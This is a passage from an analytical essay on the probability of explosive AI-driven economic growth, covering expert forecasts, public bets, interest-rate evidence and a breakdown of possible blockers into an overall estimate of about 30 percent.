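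A later panel also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent of one set of these problems.

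In the spring of 2026 the institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2030 from the experts and 2028 from the superforecasters. By September, METR's trend already implied that AI could complete tasks more than three times that long.

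The economists' 14 percent chance of rapid AI progress is therefore probably too low, but raising it would change their growth forecasts very little. Those forecasts depend on how very capable AI would affect the economy, and no one has a track record of predicting that.

Forecasts for 2030 are even weaker evidence about the rest of the century. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported in October on a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which roughly four in five people in every group expected the world to change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. The question was about how the world would look, not about GDP, and someone who agreed with the majority could still expect explosive growth in the 2050s.

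The same article reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, a prospect he called outlandish. This matches the extreme scenario in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), where GDP rises from about $31 trillion in January 2026 to $44.4 trillion in January 2030, an average of 9.4 percent a year.

### Bets on fast growth

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet Moll and Andrew Ho that American economic growth would become much faster. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15 percent above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak is the highest level in any quarter that ended at least a year earlier, so a rebound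 from a recession doesn't count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems.

| Bet on fast growth | Stake | Bet against fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |

At odds of 4 to 1, a bettor on fast growth breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 20 percent, since a 20 percent chance of gaining $4 offsets an 80 percent chance of losing $1. The bet therefore suggests that three people think the chance is higher than 20 percent and two think it is lower.

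Even these limits are approximate, because money is worth less to people who are already rich. If a boom made an extra dollar half as valuable to those betting on it, they would need a 33 percent chance of winning to break even. The terms adjust the stakes for inflation, but not for this effect. The effect may be smaller for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

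Matthew Barnett, whose estimates for remote work appeared earlier, has bet Ted Sanders and the economist Bryan Caplan that explosive growth, defined almost exactly as it is here, will occur by January 1, 2043. *Explosive Growth Bet* (Caplan, 2023) gives the terms of both bets. Sanders will pay Barnett if world output or world energy consumption in any year exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak, and otherwise Barnett will pay Sanders. The bet with Caplan depends on output alone.

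Both bets were at odds of 4 to 1, with Sanders staking $4,000 against $1,000 and Caplan staking $2,000 against $500. The loser will pay what their stake would be worth if it had been invested in a fund or index of large American companies in July 2023. Caplan explains that $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett is right. Linking the payout to share prices solves this problem only if those prices keep up with the economy.

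Barnett makes the familiar argument that companies can build AI workers much faster than people can raise children. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones such as building permits that take a decade. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" under such rules, but he would lose the bet if output grew by just over 30 percent.

The chance of explosive growth by 2100 could be much higher than the chance by 2043. Someone who in 2023 gave it a 20 percent chance by 2043, and assumed that the yearly chance would stay constant, would give it a 58 percent chance by 2100. Under the same assumption, a 1 percent chance by 2043 would grow to only 4 percent by 2100. The yearly chance could also rise if AI learned to do physical work in the 2040s, so someone could bet confidently against explosive growth by 2043 and still think it likely by the end of the century.

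### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Financial markets combine the views of far more people than any survey or bet. In a Kent Clark Center poll of economists on whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next ten years, Pete Klenow of Stanford commented, "The stock market seems to think so."

Share prices, however, are an ambiguous sign of expected growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish note in *AGI and the EMH* that faster growth would raise companies' future profits but also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. They argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are better evidence of what investors expect.

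If people expect to be much richer next year, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. The size of the effect follows in three steps:

1. An extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. If consumption grows by *g* percent a year, its value to them falls by about *σg* percent a year, where *σ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value.
2. People also care less about the future than the present, partly because they might die before it arrives. This lowers the value of next year's dollar by another *ρ* percent.
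3. Lenders need enough interest to make up for both losses, so the real interest rate is *r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

If *σ* is 1 and *ρ* is 1 percent, growth of 2 percent a year gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

A risk of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A 1 percent annual risk of extinction from AI would raise *ρ* and the interest rate by about 1 percentage point each. Low rates are therefore evidence against both explosive growth and imminent extinction.

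When Chow and colleagues wrote, long-term interest rates were low. The real rate on 30-year American government bonds averaged 0.7 percent in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in 2021 at a rate of −2.4 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it. These figures predate nearly all of the recent progress in AI, so they are poor evidence of what investors expect now.

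### How much a chance of explosive growth would matter

The 31 percent rate applies only if investors are certain of 30 percent growth. A mere chance of it has a much smaller effect. Suppose that *σ* is 1 and there is a probability *p* that a boom will make people *m* times as rich as they would otherwise be by the time a 30-year bond matures. After the boom, a dollar is worth only 1/*m* as much to them. The expected value of the dollar therefore falls by a fraction *p*(1 − 1/*m*), and the yearly interest rate has to rise by

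−ln(1 − *p*(1 − 1/*m*)) / 30.

The table gives the rise in percentage points, assuming that growth is 2 percent a year outside the boom.

| Chance of a boom within 30 years | One year of 30% growth | Ten years of 30% growth | Unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

A 50 percent chance of a single year of growth above 30 percent, which is all the definition requires, would add less than half a percentage point to the 30-year interest rate. That is too little to detect, because the American 30-year rate rose by more than 1.6 points between March and December 2022. A 50 percent chance of a ten-year boom would be easier to notice, so interest rates are much better evidence about a long boom than about one such year.

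The formula is also imprecise in ordinary times. With 2 percent growth it gives an interest rate of 3 percent, nearly twice the actual rate at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues mention aging populations and longer retirements as other influences on rates. They reasonably expect 30 percent growth to outweigh these influences if it were certain, but a 10 or 20 percent chance of it might not.

Historical data give the theory some support. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth over the following decade. But the data cover at most about 40 years, the ten-year periods overlap, and growth in the four countries moves together, so there are fewer independent observations than there appear to be. Chow and colleagues ran no formal statistical tests, and no country in the data came close to 30 percent growth.

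Interest rates might also stay low because investors haven't thought seriously about AI. Chow and colleagues estimate that investors who noticed this mistake could earn $1 trillion in the American government bond market alone by betting that rates will rise. A reward that large makes a widespread mistake less likely, but it doesn't rule one out. An investor who bet on higher rates might have to wait many years for others to reach the same view, and could lose money in the meantime.

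Another objection is that only a few people might get rich, leaving everyone else with as much reason to save as before. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30 percent couldn't happen without benefiting the whole economy. The first reply is reasonable, but the second is doubtful, because if AI did most of the work, the owners of chips and robots could receive most of the gains.

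Current bond rates reveal little about what investors expect at the end of the century. A 30-year bond sold in 2026 matures in 2056 and a 50-year bond in 2076, so under this formula neither would pay a higher rate even if every investor expected explosive growth to begin in 2080.

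## Combining the arguments into one probability

The overall probability of explosive growth this century depends mainly on two numbers: the chance that full automation becomes possible by 2100, *a*, and the chance of explosive growth if it does, *c*. A third number, *w*, is the chance of explosive growth if full automation doesn't become possible. The overall probability is

*P* = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

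Davidson puts *w* at 2 percent to allow for simulations of human brains, radical biotechnology and causes nobody has thought of, though he says 5 to 10 percent could also be reasonable. A very fast wave of partial automation would also count toward *w*. But if *a* is 80 percent, even a *w* of 10 percent adds only 2 percentage points to the total.

Each obstacle should lower only one of these numbers, but it is easy to count an obstacle twice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, treats AI researchers' median date of 2116 for automating every occupation as including the time needed to deploy the technology. Using that date to estimate *a*, and then lowering *c* because businesses adopt AI slowly, would count slow adoption twice. The survey question was about what machines would be able to do, but some respondents may have had actual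 use in mind.

### Which probability is "about even"

Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds could refer to either *P* or *c*. If *a* is 80 percent, a *c* of 50 percent makes *P* 40 percent, while a *P* of 50 percent requires a *c* of about 62 percent.

Besiroglu had already given separate figures in the spring of 2023, in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy. He put the chance of AI that matches people's abilities this century at about 80 percent, and the chance of explosive growth given such AI at 65 percent. Multiplying them gives a *P* of 52 percent, or about even. The value of *c*, 65 percent, is just inside the range of 33 to 66 percent that the paper calls "about as likely as not". With these figures, both of the paper's statements are true. However, the debate defined explosive growth differently, as growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade,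 which the two men took to mean about 20 percent a year.

Clancy put *c* at 10 to 20 percent. Combined with Besiroglu's 80 percent for *a*, that gives a *P* of 8 to 16 percent.

The difference between *P* and *c* matters less to someone who expects full automation soon. With Erdil's median date of 2040, *P* and *c* are almost equal. The same is true for Daniel Kokotajlo, who said in a debate with Erdil that there is a more than 50 percent chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026).

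### Nine possible blockers

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and rate how likely each one is to block explosive growth. They rate five as "unlikely" (10 to 33 percent): regulation, shortages of other inputs, slow automation, alignment problems and errors in measuring output. They rate the other four as "very unlikely" (1 to 10 percent): research that proves harder than expected, a preference for human-made goods, the record of past technologies, and physical limits.

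Taking the middle of each range gives 21.5 percent for each of the first five and 5.5 percent for each of the other four. If the blockers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is

0.785^5 × 0.945^4 = 0.24.

At the other extreme, the blockers could overlap completely, so that the less likely ones occur only when the most likely one does. The chance that something blocks growth is then 21.5 percent, which leaves a chance of about 78 percent that nothing does.

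| Chance of escaping every blocker | Lowest ratings | Middle ratings | Highest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockers are independent | 57% | 24% | 9% |
| Blockers overlap completely | 90% | 78% | 67% |

The middle ratings can yield the verdict of "about as likely as not" only if the blockers overlap to some extent. The ratings also don't show that a *c* below 20 percent is unreasonably low, since *c* would be 9 percent if the blockers were independent and each at the top of its range.

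Two of the nine objections don't really belong in the multiplication. Erdil and Besiroglu say that the record of past technologies adds nothing if the other objections fail. Measurement errors could push reported growth above 30 percent as well as below it. Leaving both out raises the independent figure from 24 to 32 percent, still just short of the verdict.

### Why the blockers overlap

Suppose there are only two blockers, each with a 20 percent chance of stopping explosive growth. The chance that neither stops it is 64 percent if they are independent and 80 percent if they always occur together. When blockers have a common cause, the absence of one is evidence that the cause is absent, which makes the others less likely.

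Erdil and Besiroglu think the most plausible common cause is what large numbers of very capable AI systems can achieve by working on a problem together. If they can achieve a great deal, they could probably find substitutes for scarce materials, design cheaper robots and solve alignment problems; otherwise, several obstacles would remain at once. A smaller economic payoff from AI would also reduce investment in automation and the economic loss from keeping regulations in place. Another common cause is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because a low value means that every kind of work still done by humans limits growth more.

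Suppose, for example, that there is a 50 percent chance that AI turns out to be very good at overcoming obstacles. If it does, each of the five likelier blockers has a 5 percent chance of stopping growth, and each of the other four has a 1 percent chance. Otherwise, the chances are 38 and 10 percent. The averages are still 21.5 and 5.5 percent. But the chance that no blocker stops growth is 74 percent in the first case and 6 percent in the second, which averages to 40 percent, compared with 24 percent if the blockers were independent. If the favorable case had a two-thirds chance, and the blockers were worse in the other case to keep the averages the same, the result would be 50 percent.

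Erdil and Besiroglu don't say how strong they think the correlation is, so readers can't check how they got from the ratings to the verdict.

Some of the blockers are also negatively correlated. More powerful AI would frighten governments more and could do more damage if it were misaligned, so regulation or a catastrophe could become more likely as technical obstacles became less likely. The blockers therefore probably overlap a good deal, but far from completely.

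### How far to trust the growth models

Even if none of the nine blockers applies, the growth models could be wrong, because economists have tested them only on economies in which people do most of the work. Clancy explains that modelers try to choose simplifications that don't affect the answer, but the further a model is applied from the setting it was built for, the more likely it is that one of those simplifications matters.

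Samuel Hammond gave a more detailed criticism in the Foundation for American Innovation's 2023 reply to Erdil and Besiroglu. He considers the models useful as thought experiments but expects a large, temporary rise in growth instead of an explosion.

One of his objections is that the models are too sensitive to small changes in *α*, the returns to accumulable inputs, because growth slows over time if *α* is just below 1 and accelerates if it is just above 1. This matters a lot for the distant future but much less for the 30 percent threshold. If growth starts at 35 percent a year, then by the time output has risen tenfold, growth is about 31 percent if *α* is 0.95 and about 39 percent if *α* is 1.05, so both economies would have had several years of growth above 30 percent. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if *r* + *d* exceeds 1, and the sum is about 1.32, so a small change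 wouldn't stop the acceleration.

Hammond makes a stronger argument when he says that increasing returns in one business may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria that sells more pizza can spend more on improving its methods, but customers eventually want hamburgers too, and better methods for making pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. In some newer growth models, a larger economy spreads its research over more products, which cancels out the increasing returns.

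Davidson found that one of these models, by Pietro Peretto, had strange implications. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and output would become infinite in finite time if a law banned new firms. The model still made him slightly more inclined to expect steady growth.

Hammond also doubts that a model's fit to past data is strong evidence that the model is right. He quotes the economist David Deming, who joked that research had found people's skills explain somewhere between 0 and 100 percent of why some countries are richer than others. The return to research of 0.32 has a similar weakness, because it comes from an economy with human researchers and may not hold when AI multiplies research effort many times over. Hammond expects the return to fall toward zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough.

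These are good reasons to lower *c*, but not to near zero. Hammond doubts that growth could reach 30 percent "on a sustained basis", while the definition requires only one year. The argument from cheap digital workers also doesn't depend on increasing returns or on a particular return to research.

Davidson adds that even someone who distrusts every growth model shouldn't rule out explosive growth. The growth rate has risen greatly in the past, and someone who doesn't know why can't be confident that it won't rise again. Ruling out explosive growth requires a positive reason to reject every theory in which it happens.

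### Base rates and forecasters

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. We can use one to check the models, but it depends heavily on which cases seem similar. The chance of explosive growth is tiny if we judge by electricity, cars and computers, but much higher if we judge by the rise in growth over thousands of years.

Davidson built a simple model to extrapolate the longer record. Each time world output rises by 60 percent, the model multiplies the growth rate by a factor drawn at random from past changes, with more weight on recent ones. With Davidson's preferred settings, the model gives a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2093 and a 15 percent chance that it never happens.

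Those settings give growth in 1820 about half the weight of growth in 2000. Reducing that weight to about a quarter moves the median date from 2093 to about 2129. Davidson doesn't take the exact dates seriously. The result mainly shows that history alone can justify almost any probability from near zero to about one half.

Forecasters give lower figures, but few of them have directly estimated the chance of explosive growth. Davidson cites a 2018 survey that asked experts for the average growth of world income per person up to 2100. All of them gave at least a 90 percent chance that the average would be 6 percent a year or less. Davidson infers that they probably gave explosive growth less than a 1 percent chance, but that doesn't follow from their answers. If income per person grew by 2 percent a year for 70 years and by 30 percent a year for 10, the average would still be only about 5 percent.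 The experts also saw growth data for the 20th century but no information about advanced AI.

The 2026 survey of economists is better evidence because it described very capable AI, but it covered only the years to 2049. Clancy's range of 10 to 20 percent is therefore useful as a skeptical economist's direct estimate of *c*, although it is only one person's view and uses a slightly different definition.

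The people who calculate high probabilities may also be unrepresentative. In the first version of their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu said they had searched harder for arguments against explosive growth than for arguments in favor, but had still come to find it more plausible than economists seemed to in informal polls. Studying the arguments may give people good reason to be more confident, or the people who study them may be the ones who already found the idea plausible.

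The models deserve more weight than the skeptical forecasts because they cover what happens when labor becomes something people can buy and accumulate, which has no precedent in modern economies. But they shouldn't get all the weight, because they leave out most of what economists know about how slowly businesses change. Giving the models two thirds of the weight and the skeptical forecasts one third is a reasonable compromise, though no evidence supports those exact shares.

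### What each position could imply

The figures below are illustrations. Besiroglu's figures are his own, from 2023, and 15 percent is the middle of Clancy's range for *c*. People who hold each view could accept the other inputs. The totals include a *w* of 2 percent.

| Position | Full automation by 2100 (*a*) | Explosive growth if it arrives (*c*) | Overall (*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu's 2023 figures | 80% | 65% | 52% |
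| Middle of Erdil and Besiroglu's range, with Erdil's 2040 median | 97% | 50% | 49% |
| Moll and Imas's doubts about the next 15 years, with an open mind about later decades | 80% | 35% | 28% |
| Jones and Tonetti's long delay before machines do the last tasks | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Clancy's view of growth, with Besiroglu's chance of full automation | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology | 44% | 10% | 6% |

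The highest value of *c* is more than six times the lowest, while the highest value of *a* is about twice the lowest. Even people who agreed about when AI would be able to do every job could therefore have very different overall probabilities.

### A reasoned range

The evidence on each blocker supports somewhat different ratings from Erdil and Besiroglu's. If full automation arrives at least a few decades before 2100, 20 percent is reasonable for shortages of other inputs and 15 percent each for regulation and alignment. Slow adoption should get about 25 percent, because growth can stay below 30 percent if AI takes over a modest share of the remaining tasks each year. A preference for human-made goods should get about 10 percent, since nobody has measured how much people would want such goods. About 5 percent each is reasonable for research getting harder and for measurement errors. Physical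 limits and the record of past technologies add little, because the other ratings and the doubts about the models already cover most of their effect.

The chance of escaping all of these blockers would be 35 percent if they were independent and 75 percent if they overlapped completely. A figure of about 50 percent allows for substantial overlap and for the possibility that more powerful AI would provoke stronger opposition.

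The overall probability then follows in three steps:

1. Giving the 50 percent figure two thirds of the weight, and Clancy's 15 percent one third, makes *c* about 38 percent.
2. Full automation has about a 70 percent chance of becoming possible by 2070 and a further 10 percent chance by 2100. If it comes after 2070, growth has less time to speed up, so *c* is perhaps half as high. Together these cases contribute about 29 percentage points.
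3. A *w* of 2 percent adds less than half a point.

The total is about 29 percent, almost the same as Davidson's 30 percent from 2021, but for different reasons. Full automation now looks much more likely than the 45 percent chance he gave a virtual worker by 2080, but his 60 percent for *c* is higher than the estimate used here. He said he would have put *c* at about 75 percent if he had estimated it directly instead of multiplying its parts. Breaking a question into many possible obstacles can make an outcome look less likely than it is, especially if the obstacles overlap.

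The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Lower value | Overall | Higher value | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between blockers | None | 22% | Complete | 42% |
| Weight on the models instead of the skeptics | One third | 20% | All | 38% |
| Full automation by 2070 and by 2100 | 50% and 60% | 22% | 90% and 95% | 36% |
| Explosive growth without full automation (*w*) | 0% | 29% | 10% | 31% |

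The overall probability would be about 12 percent if every input took its lower value and about 70 percent if every input took its higher value. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a reasonable range is 15 to 50 percent, with a best estimate of about 30 percent.

The overlap between blockers changes the result most, by 20 percentage points, and the weight given to the models changes it almost as much. Both affect *c*. The date of full automation matters less, since the overall probability would rise only to about 38 percent even if full automation were certain to become possible by 2070.
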